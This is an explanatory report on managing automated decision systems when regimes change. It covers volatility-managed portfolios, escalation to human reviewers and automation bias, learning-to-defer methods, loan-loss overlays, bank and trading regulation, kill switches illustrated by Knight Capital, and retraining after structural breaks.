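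A managed portfolio can have a large alpha without convincingly raising the Sharpe ratio. A positive alpha means that some mix of the managed and unmanaged portfolios would have beaten the unmanaged one alone, but investors can know the right mix only afterwards. Cederburg and colleagues tested how investors would have done if they had chosen the mix from past data. After adjusting for risk, they did worse in 72 of the 103 cases than if they had used only the unmanaged strategy and a safe asset. For the market, the Sharpe ratio was 0.42 with the managed portfolio in the mix and 0.46 without it. Past data were a poor guide to the best mix because the relation between the managed and unmanaged portfolios kept changing.

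They also tested the assumption that volatility is unrelated to later returns. If that were true and volatility persisted, volatility management should have improved about 66 of the 103 strategies. It improved only 53, a significantly lower number, which suggests that returns tend to be somewhat higher after volatile months. This is perhaps the most important result in the paper, because it explains why a rule that controls risk so well doesn't reliably improve the return earned for taking it.

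The study is a weaker argument against cutting exposure when the owner has already decided to limit risk. Such an owner doesn't need to find the best mix of two portfolios, and the near-tie of 53 to 50 means that steadier risk did not systematically lower the Sharpe ratio, before trading costs. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2022), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, cite research by Barroso and Detzel in which those costs eliminated the gains. Their own version combines several strategies and changes the weight of each with market volatility. They report that, on new data and after costs, it beats the same combination with fixed weights.

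#### Which assets benefit

Harvey and colleagues found that cutting exposure when volatility rises increased Sharpe ratios for shares and corporate debt but had almost no effect for government bonds, currencies and commodities. For US shares from 1927 to 2017, the ratio rose from 0.40 to between 0.48 and 0.51, depending on how quickly the volatility estimate responded. For US government bonds from 1963 to 2017, it fell because bonds lost money during the quiet 1960s and 1970s, when a fund using this strategy would have held the most.

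They attribute the difference to how volatility changes when prices fall. Share prices tend to become more volatile as they fall, so a fund that targets volatility sells after losses and buys after gains, much like a momentum trader. Momentum was profitable in their data, and the degree to which volatility targeting resembled a momentum strategy explained 45% to 60% of the variation in its benefit between assets. If this is right, the improvement came from betting that falls would continue, a bet that loses money when prices reverse, as they did in April 2025.

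*Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach* (2026), the longest recent test of the market rule, found similar results. It applied Moreira and Muir's method to the S&P 500 from 2000 to January 2026. The Sharpe ratio rose from 0.335 to 0.407, but most of the gain came from the long decline of 2000 to 2004, so an investor who started later would have benefited much less.

#### Momentum crashes

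The strongest case for targeting comes from strategies that do badly in rebounds. A momentum strategy on individual shares buys those that rose most over the past year and bets against those that fell most. Daniel and Moskowitz (2015), in *Momentum Crashes*, studied such a strategy in US shares from 1927 to 2013. Its worst losses came when a volatile market suddenly recovered from a fall. From March to May 2009, the shares it bet against rose 163%, while those it held rose 8%.

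The cause is a change in what the strategy holds. After a long market fall, the biggest losers are mostly shares that move more than the market does. Some groups of them move by more than 3% for each 1% move in the market, while the past winners may move by less than 0.5%. The strategy has therefore become a large bet against a recovery without anyone deciding that it should.

From 1934 to 2013, the unmanaged momentum strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.68. Scaling it by its volatility over the previous 126 trading days raised the ratio to 1.04. A version that also forecast the average return, using only data available at the time, reached 1.19. All nine momentum strategies in Cederburg and colleagues' sample also improved, five of them significantly.

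The rule also reacted late in Daniel and Moskowitz's main constant-volatility strategy, where exposure reached its lowest point in June 2009, just after the three-month crash. The version with forecasts sometimes needed leverage above 5, and Daniel and Moskowitz warn that it would cost more to trade than the simpler strategies.

Before choosing a rule, an owner should find out how the strategy has behaved in past recoveries. Cutting exposure when markets are volatile helps a strategy that loses money in rebounds, but a fund that just holds shares earns some of its best returns during them.

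### Lower volumes, wider margins and smaller loans

Outside financial markets, a company can cut exposure by making fewer decisions, requiring a larger margin for error, or risking less on each decision. A company like Zillow can do all three by buying fewer homes, bidding further below its valuations, and avoiding expensive homes.

Suppose the company bids 4% below the price it expects to receive after costs, and all its forecasts share an error with a standard deviation of 3%. The chance of losing money on a large batch of homes is about 9%. If the standard deviation doubles to 6%, the chance rises to 25%. Halving purchases leaves the chance at 25% but halves the size of any loss. Bidding 8% below the expected price brings the chance back to 9% but reduces volume, because fewer owners will accept. The margin may need to be even wider, since sellers are more likely to accept offers that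 are too high.

Volatility targeting is difficult to copy directly because the house buyer learns its forecast errors months later, while a fund has a new return every day. A staged rule tied to an early signal, such as how long homes take to sell, may be more practical than a formula that needs many recent errors.

Existing exposure is also much harder for a lender to reduce than for a fund, which can sell half its shares in a day. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 three-year loans of equal size each month, to be repaid in full at the end, and has 36,000 outstanding. If it halves new lending, the number outstanding falls by only 4% in three months and takes three years to halve. Reducing the unused part of customers' credit limits works faster, but it withdraws credit when customers may need it most. A lender must therefore rely mainly on caps set in advance, as a fund does for the first day of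 a crisis.

A hospital can't choose how many patients it has. Staff can raise the score at which a sepsis program sends an alert so that they have fewer alerts to answer, but some patients who need treatment will then get no alert. This reduces the hospital's reliance on the software but not the risk to patients, so the hospital needs another way to find the patients the program no longer flags.

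## Passing decisions to people

The owner of a struggling system can also pass decisions from the software to people, which is known as escalation. For example, a hospital that raises its threshold for sepsis alerts could ask nurses to check patients who score just below it. Escalation can cover single cases, such as one loan application, or the whole system. Most research is about single cases.

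### Five choices

The owner has to decide which cases go to a person, who receives them, how long that person has, what they see, and what the system does in the meantime. The table shows one possible set of choices for a bank whose software grants and refuses loans.

| Choice | The bank's answer | Problem in a regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases | Applicants unlike those in the training data | Far more applicants qualify at once |
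| Who receives them | Credit officers | They are also busy with existing borrowers in trouble |
| How long they have | One working day | The backlog uses up the day |
| What they see | The application and the model's estimate | Both may describe conditions that have ended |
| What happens meanwhile | The bank makes no offer | A delay for a few people becomes a freeze on lending |

### How many reviewers a system needs

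Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 decisions an hour and refers 2% of them to people, who take 3 minutes to review each one. Those 20 cases occupy one reviewer full time. If a regime change raises referrals to 30%, the bank needs fifteen reviewers to handle the 300 cases an hour.

Referrals to human reviewers can rise sharply when an input becomes more volatile. If the input follows a bell curve and the software refers the most extreme 2% of its values, doubling the standard deviation raises referrals to about 24%, and increasing it by a factor of about 2.2 raises them to 30%. A rule that refers cases in which the model is unsure can fail in the opposite way. If the model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, it may refer fewer cases just as it starts to make more mistakes.

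One and fifteen reviewers are also minimums, because cases don't arrive at regular intervals. A reviewer with exactly an hour of work per hour can't catch up after a busy spell, so the queue keeps growing. With two reviewers and random arrivals, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about a minute.

If referrals reach 300 an hour and the bank still has only those two reviewers, they finish 40 and leave 260. After an eight-hour day the backlog is 2,080 cases, which would take the two of them another 52 hours to clear. Unfamiliar cases may also take longer to judge, and at 6 minutes each the bank would need 30 reviewers to keep up. AI agents can act much faster than this, and Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England has called it unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every action they take.

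### What the system does while it waits

In this example, the reviewers reach only 13% of the referred cases in time. The default, meaning whatever the system does until a person decides, determines the outcome of the other 87%, so it matters more than the rule for choosing which cases to refer.

Suppose the model is wrong in 35% of the 300 referred cases, acting on a wrong prediction costs $1,000, and delaying a decision costs $100. The reviewers pick 40 cases at random and never make a mistake.

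| Policy | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| Act on the model's output, review 40 random cases | $91,000 |
| Act on the model's output, review 40 cases the model got wrong | $65,000 |
| Hold every case until someone reviews it, pick 40 at random | $26,000 |

Even a perfect rule for choosing which cases to review saves only $26,000 an hour, because the reviewers can't reach the other 65 mistakes. Changing the default for unreviewed cases saves $65,000 an hour. The default makes little difference in calm conditions, when reviewers see every referred case within minutes, so its owner may never have examined it closely.

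Holding is the better default in this example if a delay costs less than $350, which is 35% of $1,000. A lender can often wait a day, but in a hospital a delay may be more dangerous than an unnecessary alert. A trading system can stop opening new positions, but it has no neutral default for its existing positions, because keeping them also risks a loss. The cost of a delay can also rise with the number of cases. If the bank holds 260 applications an hour, it has suspended about a quarter of its lending decisions.

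### Do people correct the model's mistakes?

Human reviewers make mistakes, which the discussion so far has ignored. They are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when there is good reason to reject it.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public studies with 1,074 participants. In the art and dermatology studies, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy by 17.2 percentage points in art and 7.1 in dermatology. It misled many participants even though they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which is a commonly suggested safeguard for reviewers.

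The chess study in the same paper is closer to a regime change, because the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. Performance fell sharply and then partly recovered over the next ten trials. Ten trials are too few to tell whether people would have recovered fully. In a fast-moving system, though, even a short period of misplaced trust can do serious damage.

Telling people to be more sceptical isn't a complete answer. In the art study, the participants who coped best with wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. In another of the studies, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance but barely changed their results when the advice was bad.

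*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, shows that people who struggle to tell an AI's correct advice from its wrong advice can do worse by overriding it. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, rejecting correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Together with the paper's other results, these figures imply that the advice was right about 75% of the time, so participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they made the right choice about whether to follow the AI in only about 64% of trials, compared with about 75% for someone who always followed it.

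These rates also give a rough idea of when review is worthwhile. Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, so that overriding a wrong answer corrects it, and reviewers keep overriding at the same rates. Review then improves accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than about 42% of the cases they see. In the earlier example of a changing mix of regimes, review would reduce accuracy from 90% to about 69% in calm periods, and from 65% to about 61% in turbulent ones. Review would help only if the model became much less accurate or the referral rule became much better at picking out its mistakes.

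Participants whose display gave separate advice for each type of input, along with explanations, made the right choice in 66.9% of trials, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. The improvement came from following the AI more often, with no detectable gain in catching its mistakes. Such a display is useful while the model is mostly right but could do harm once it isn't.

People may adjust if they learn quickly that the advice is bad. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer after each question, and within a few rounds their reliance on a language model reflected its accuracy. The paper notes that such prompt, clear feedback may be uncommon outside the laboratory. Because of the label delay in lending, a credit officer could receive no useful correction during an entire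 turbulent period.

### Fatigue and lack of practice

Reviewers also get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A regime change that multiplies referrals could cause similar fatigue when accuracy matters most.

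A reviewer who joins during a long calm period may well see no turbulence in the first year. If the software also handles all the ordinary cases, the reviewer gets little practice at those either. Skill and attention would probably decline under these conditions, but the evidence on radiologists concerns hours of work, not years of calm.

The owner could mix past crises and deliberately wrong recommendations into the reviewers' normal work. This would give the reviewers practice and let the owner measure their rate of catching mistakes before anything depends on it. It would also take up reviewing time, which is another reason to employ more reviewers than the average workload requires.

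### Learning to defer

The usual referral rule considers only the model's uncertainty. Learning to defer is a family of methods that also consider how good the reviewer is. The software refers a case when

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the model's best answer is right

If the model has a 70% chance of being right about an applicant and the reviewer is right in 80% of similar cases, the case goes to the reviewer. Software can learn both probabilities from past cases for which it has the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer.

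A regime change can make the estimates of both the model's and the reviewer's accuracy wrong. If the software still gives the model a 90% chance of being right when the true figure is 55%, it keeps cases that it should refer to the reviewer. The 80% estimate for the reviewer may also be out of date. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested combinations of human and model forecasts on topics left out of training. The relation between the two could change between tasks in ways that were hard to anticipate.

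#### When the reviewer changes

Mou and colleagues designed software that allows for changes in the reviewer's accuracy over time. It learns how accuracy usually varies during a working session and, in one version, also uses the reviewer's recent record. They tested it on a standard set of small photographs, with simulated reviewers based on the accuracy of three real people. Compared with a method that assumes constant accuracy, the version that uses the recent record raised the combined accuracy of person and software by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points for the three simulated reviewers. The gains were similar with the real people's answers, though the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

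Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern in the reviewer's accuracy, and the software kept nearly all of its advantage without any feedback on the reviewer's answers. Feedback helped more when accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even then it added at most about 0.6 points for the reviewer whose accuracy varied most.

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) make fatigue depend on the number of cases the software refers. In one of their tests, the simulated reviewer's accuracy peaks at 80–100% but can fall to 40–50% after enough referrals, below the model's 65%. Software that plans for this decline can save the reviewer for cases where a second opinion is most valuable. Zhang and colleagues report that their method beat the alternatives at every level of referral, but they simulated both the reviewers and the fatigue.

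These methods could be dangerous in a regime change. When the reviewer seems tired, the software decides more cases itself, which helps only if the model still works. Mou and colleagues assume that the relation between images and correct answers stays fixed, and they warn that their method can reduce human oversight when the model makes mistakes. If turbulence makes both the model and the reviewer less accurate, the software may detect only the reviewer's errors and give more decisions to the failing model.

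#### When the task changes

Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, study a task that changes over time. Their system either makes its own forecast or pays a fee to consult one of several outside forecasters. They assume that hidden regimes affect how all the forecasts behave, much as in the two-state model, so consulting one forecaster also changes the system's estimates for the others.

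On three real datasets, the method's total cost (squared error plus fees) was 9.6%, 1.7% and 1.2% lower than that of the best of eight alternatives. In artificial data with regime switches, accounting for the switches reduced the cost by 43%.

The outside forecasters were other models, not people, so they didn't tire or defer to the system's forecast. The method also learns from an archive of every available forecaster's prediction for each date. A bank usually has a reviewer's opinion only on the cases it referred, and it has no archive for a regime that has never occurred.

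### Overriding prices

At the online fashion shop Zalando, an algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers can replace it with a larger one. These overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment that tested the value of the overrides by blocking some at random.

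The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only overrides that a company formula predicted would do badly. Blocking them significantly increased profits. The second covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. This reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. Overrides that the formula predicted would do well increased profits, so it seems best to block the worst overrides and keep the rest.

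This result is consistent with the differences between managers and the algorithm. Managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it appears in the sales data. But they choose one discount for every country, while the algorithm can adjust discounts to local demand.

The experiments were not designed to test a regime change, and the filter might fail during one. The formula predicts the profit margins for the manager's price and the algorithm's, then compares them. If demand changes abruptly, those predictions may be wrong, and the filter could block the managers who have understood the change.

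The number of overrides doesn't show whether they are right. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a retailer whose buyers rejected more than half of an algorithm's suggestions for products to drop. The company couldn't tell whether the buyers were acting on knowledge or pride, so researchers designed an experiment that followed the buyers' decisions in some stores.

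Overrides also change the sales data behind the algorithm's future recommendations, according to *Should managers override algorithmic pricing recommendations?*, the consultancy CRA's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and colleagues. If a manager cuts a price from $50 to $35, the company never learns how many units it would have sold at $50. Leaving a small random share of the algorithm's prices unchanged would preserve some of that information.

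### What a person may know

A person has a clear advantage over a model when they know of a cause that isn't in the model's data. In March 2020, a grocery buyer who had heard about a coming lockdown could expect empty shelves before they affected a 30-day average. A credit officer could know that the government was about to let borrowers suspend payments, which had not happened in any earlier recession in the bank's data.

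A trader who sees only the same falling prices as the software has no advantage over it. Neither predicted the fall, and the trader has less time to think. Even knowing the cause may not be enough. In April 2025, traders knew that tariffs had set off the fall in share prices, but that didn't help them predict the rebound.

An owner can apply this distinction by asking reviewers to write down any information they have that the model lacks. If they can't name any, the override is probably just a different guess from the same data. The owner could also use the notes to check later which kinds of information had helped.

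### Overlays on loan-loss models

When the same cause affects thousands of cases, correcting them one by one is too slow. Managers can instead apply an overlay, a recorded correction to the model's output as a whole. Many banks did this in 2020 when estimating future losses on their loans.

Loan-loss models often use unemployment to predict defaults. In 2020 unemployment jumped, but governments also supported incomes and many borrowers could suspend their payments. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and loses half the value of any loan that defaults. In normal times its model predicts that 2% will default, for a loss of $100 million. After unemployment jumps, the model predicts 6%, or $300 million. The managers expect government support to halve the number of defaults, so they apply an overlay that reduces the estimate to $150 million.

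Knowledge like this can justify an overlay, because the model had no data on such support. Banks also used overlays to raise their estimates for hotels and airlines, because a model that treated all companies alike could underestimate the danger to those industries.

Many large banks set aside more for losses in 2020 than they turned out to need, and released part of the money in 2021. This doesn't show that the overlays were bad, because reserves have to allow for outcomes worse than the one that occurs, and nobody knew in spring 2020 how long government support would last. The totals also combine the models' errors with the managers'. To judge an overlay, a bank has to keep both the original estimate and the corrected one and compare each with the eventual losses. If the bank in the example lost $120 million, its overlay removed most of the model's error, although the final estimate was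 still too high.

The European Central Bank later criticised broad overlays that banks had not tied to particular risks or groups of borrowers. Such overlays are hard to check and remove, since no particular event shows that the reason for them has passed.

Leaving an overlay in place too long can be as harmful as choosing the wrong size. Suppose the bank refits its model to data from 2020 and the new version predicts 3% defaults instead of 6%. The estimate is now $150 million without any correction. If the overlay still halves it, the bank sets aside only $75 million and has counted the government's support twice. The refitted model may also have learned that unemployment has little effect on defaults, so it could underestimate them in a recession without such support.

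An overlay should therefore have a stated reason, an owner and an expiry date. It should also not depend on the targets of the people who set it. The increases that Zillow's managers allegedly made to meet their purchase targets would fail this last requirement.

### Current guidance

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7 (2011), with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance states that a model that no longer performs as expected may need overlays, adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy. It also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes when the model's design relies heavily on expert judgement. The same comparison would be a sensible test for overlays.

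SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. Generative AI and AI agents are outside its scope, but banks remain responsible for choosing suitable controls for them. According to the OCC's announcement of the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

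The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises this gap. It argues that when several agents work on one process, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so mistakes can spread without anyone being clearly responsible. Reviewing each agent's decisions separately might not catch these mistakes.

The UK's equivalent, SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It doesn't exclude AI, and it gives overlays more attention than the US guidance does. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to document them, arrange independent reviews and have procedures for models that underperform.

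International guidance is still in draft. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB (2026)), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, proposed 12 practices for financial institutions that use AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight and performance management among them. Unlike SR 26-2, the proposals also cover generative AI and agents, as XBRL International's *FSB consults on responsible AI adoption in finance* (2026) reports. The consultation closed in July. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA (2026)), an industry body, asked the FSB not to let the practices become prescriptive.

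The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, override outputs and stop the systems. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness, but not trading shares.

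In 2026 the EU postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't set a number of reviewers per decision, so each lender must work out how many it would need if referrals rose from 2% to 30%.

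## Stopping, retraining and restarting a system

If smaller positions and human review don't contain the losses, the owner can stop the system, usually with a kill switch that also cancels its pending actions. A kill switch affects only one firm's system, whereas a circuit breaker halts trading for everyone in a market.

### What a stop has to specify

A plan for stopping a system should specify what triggers the stop, who may order it, how to handle unfinished work and what simpler fallback to use. These are possible plans for three systems.

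| | Trading fund | Lender | Sepsis alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Positions or losses above a set limit | Early missed payments at twice the expected rate | More alerts than nurses can answer for two shifts |
| Who may stop it | The software at the limit, any trader or risk manager before that | Head of credit risk | Senior nurse or doctor on duty |
| Unfinished business | Cancel orders, then sell holdings over five days | Honour offers already made, hold open applications | Review every patient with an open alert |
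| Fallback | Cash | Officers decide small loans by checklist | Regular checks of vital signs |

A trading system can build up a ruinous position in minutes, so its software should stop automatically at the limit. Lenders lose money over months, so their staff have time to meet and decide whether to stop the system.

It makes sense to let more people stop a system than restart it. Someone who fears blame for a false alarm will tend to wait, and in a fast system waiting usually does more harm than a needless stop.

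The fallback should work without recent data and shouldn't depend on the inputs that led to the main system's errors. If a lender replaces its model with an older one fitted to the same calm years, the older model may repeat the mistake.

### Why a stopped system isn't necessarily safe

Stopping a system leaves its owner with the risks the system was managing. Suppose a bank has sold customers options to buy shares at a fixed price. At today's prices, a 1% rise would lose the bank as much on these options as it would gain on $50 million of shares, so a hedging program holds $50 million of shares. As prices rise, the options become more sensitive to further rises, and the program has to buy more shares. If someone stops the program and prices rise until a full hedge would take $80 million of shares, $30 million of the bank's exposure is unhedged, and another 1% rise costs it about $300,000.

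Cancelling orders can also create a new risk. If a fund has bought one stock and is about to sell a similar one as a hedge, a kill switch that cancels the sale leaves the fund with a large exposure to the market instead of a small exposure to the difference between the two prices.

Selling everything takes time. If a fund without leverage sells a fifth of its original holdings at the end of each day while daily volatility is 2%, the standard deviation of its five-day result is about 3%, compared with 4.5% if it had sold nothing. Deciding to stop therefore removes only about a third of that week's risk.

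When a hospital switches off an alert program, the remaining risk falls on patients. Suppose a program sends 100 sepsis alerts a day, 20 of them for patients who have sepsis, and nurses would notice 12 of those 20 in time without the alerts. Switching the program off spares the nurses 80 false alarms a day, but eight patients a day get treatment later than they should.

### Knight Capital

The best-known example of a firm that couldn't stop its system is the US broker Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading on 1 August 2012. A mistake in installing software caused the trading, not a regime change, but the case shows what can go wrong when a firm has no plan for stopping its system.

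*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a software update at Knight went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm was updating a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled them.

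The program made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed the limit in less than a second. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it.

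Knight had no procedure for halting the program, so its engineers looked for the fault while it was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail as the eighth had. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

If Knight's losses had built up evenly, a stop after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the program that sent the orders.

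A limit on net exposure (shares owned minus shares owed) would have worked poorly at Knight, whose net exposure at the end was only about $350 million, or 5% of the combined value of the shares it owned and owed. A market-wide volatility alarm might not have gone off either. A stop therefore needs triggers based on the system's own behaviour, such as the number of orders it sends and the total size of its positions.

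### Trading rules in the US, EU and UK

Knight's was the first enforcement case under the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, and the firm paid $12 million to settle it (SEC, 2013). *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (SEC, 2010) introduced the rule less than two years before Knight's losses. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. In the Knight case, the SEC based the need for a shutdown procedure on the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access.

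European rules are more explicit. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. These are the duties most relevant to stopping:

| Subject | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Kill switch | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut an algorithm down without disorderly trading, and have other ways to manage open positions |
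| Repeated trades | Disable a strategy after a set number of executions until a designated person switches it back on |
| Monitoring | Generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event |
| Testing | Check that algorithms work in stressed markets and that systems can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months |

*Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm doesn't need one button for all its systems, but that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order at once.

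The same regulation remains part of UK law. The National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* reports a consultation, open until 6 November 2026, whose proposals would change only a record-keeping detail and some cross-references in the regulation.

The required kill switch cancels orders but does not close positions. If Knight had used one after 45 minutes, it would still have held billions of dollars of unwanted shares. The volume test can also be too weak after six quiet months, because twice the highest volume from that period may be less than the volume in a crisis. Most order controls check for mistakes in price, size or number, but a model that has stopped working in a new regime can send ordinary orders in the wrong direction. Its owner therefore also needs limits on losses and positions.

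#### How well firms comply

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten firms that trade with their own money. Its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) finds that all of them had adequate controls on outgoing orders, but some had tested their algorithms on too few market scenarios, and in certain cases it was unclear who was responsible for a control. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) later disclosed that the regulator had used attestations (formal assurances) with two firms to make sure they improved. The published findings don't address kill switches, so they are only indirect evidence that these firms could stop trading quickly.

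A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted EU supervisors to conduct their own review in 2024. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had built order controls into their trading, but practices varied and were not always robust. The briefing, which is not binding, says that traders should not be able to override the strictest limits on their own and that firms should retest their controls after a major change in market conditions.

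A limit set during a calm period can stop a system that still works. Suppose a firm blocks any order priced more than 3% away from the previous day's close. In the example market, the closing price moves that far about 50 times as often in turbulent periods as in calm ones. The block could stop a hedging program on the days when it is needed most.

### What retraining can fix

The developer can retrain the model on newer data, with or without stopping the system first. Recalibration is a smaller change that updates only a few numbers, such as the volatility estimate. Both are more effective the sooner the new data show what has changed.

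Suppose the example market has been turbulent for 20 days. If returns follow a bell curve, the standard error of a volatility estimate from n days is about 1/√(2n) of its value, or 16% for 20 days. The developer's estimate will probably fall between 1.7% and 2.3%, which is close enough to set position sizes. The standard error of the average daily return is 2%/√20, or 0.45%, which is more than ten times the 0.04% a day that the strategy is supposed to earn.

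Waiting for more data isn't practical, because the developer would need 10,000 turbulent days to bring the standard error of the average return down to 0.02%, and the example market takes more than 400 years to produce that many. A developer can therefore recalibrate scale within weeks, but can't learn from returns alone whether the strategy still picks the right direction. Extreme days make volatility estimates less precise in real markets than in this example, but volatility is still far easier to estimate than the average return.

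### Choosing the window after a break

A long window mixes data from two regimes, while a short one contains too little data. The table shows this for volatility estimates that weight every day in the window equally.

| Window | Typical error in steady conditions | Days for the estimate to reach 1.8% after volatility rises from 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 16% | 15 |
| 60 days | 9% | 45 |
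| 250 days | 4.5% | 187 |

The average turbulent spell lasts 50 days, so the 250-day window usually doesn't get there at all.

When a system is retrained after an alarm, keeping some data from before the change can make its forecasts more accurate than discarding all of it. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2007) shows that the older data bias the estimate towards the old conditions but also make it less noisy, and the second effect can be larger. If the alarm came from a CUSUM test, the last day on which the test's running sum was zero is a natural estimate of the last calm day, and so of where the older data end.

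Which effect is larger depends on what the developer is estimating. Suppose volatility has doubled and the average return has fallen from 0.04% a day to zero.

| Data used | Typical error in volatility | Typical error in average return |
|---|---|---|
| 20 turbulent days | 16% | 0.45 percentage points |
| The same days and 500 calm ones | 47% | 0.06 percentage points |

Including the calm days badly distorts the volatility estimate, but it reduces the error in the estimated average return by almost nine-tenths, even though those days come from a regime that has ended. Using only the 20 new days would estimate the average return better only if the average daily return had changed by more than about 0.46 percentage points. A model can therefore need a short window for estimating volatility and a long one for forecasting direction.

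The smaller error doesn't show that the strategy still works. With 500 calm days in the data, the estimated return averages 0.038% a day, close to what the developer believed before, although the true figure is now zero.

In practice, nobody knows the exact date or size of a break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest choosing the estimation window that would have given the best recent forecasts, or averaging the forecasts from windows of several lengths. Averaging seems safer soon after a break, when there are few recent forecasts to compare.

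### Learning from earlier crises

If turbulence recurs, data from old crises may be better for retraining than data from last month, when the market was calm. Ten years of the example market contain about 227 turbulent days, enough to estimate turbulent volatility with a standard error of about 5%. However, the old data may mislead the system if the new crisis is different.

A compromise is to start from the average volatility of earlier crises and give the new data more weight as they arrive. Suppose volatility differs between crises by about 25% of its average level. After five days, the estimate from the current crisis has a standard error of 32%, so it should get 38% of the weight. That share should rise to 71% after 20 days and 86% after 50. This is a simple form of Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's approach to past breaks. Its weak point is the 25% figure, which a developer would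 have to estimate from four or five crises.

Some developers might instead count each crisis day ten times when they fit the model. This gives turbulent periods more weight, but repeating the data from 2008 adds no new information.

### Models fitted to the crisis

A model can also fit the crisis too well. Suppose a bank sets its 1% VaR at about 4.65%, based on 50 turbulent days, and the market then returns to calm. Losses above that level now occur less than once in 2,000 years. The VaR is as wrong as it was at the start of the crisis, but the error is easy to miss because the bank sees no exceptions. Until someone checks, the bank holds too much capital or trades too little.

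Errors about direction can be more expensive. Suppose prices fall by an average of 0.4% a day during a 50-day spell. If the true average were still a gain of 0.04% a day, about 6% of 50-day spells would be at least this bad by chance. A model refitted to those days alone would forecast further falls and bet against the market, then lose money in the recovery.

Stopping a system can cut off the data needed to correct it. If a lender refuses every restaurant during a crisis, it never finds out which ones would have repaid, and retraining cannot recover that information. Approving a small random sample of these applicants would provide repayment data, though some would default.

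### How often to retrain

Retraining more often doesn't help much if the window is too long. With a 250-day window, the volatility estimate is still only 1.11% after 20 turbulent days, even if the developer refits the model every evening.

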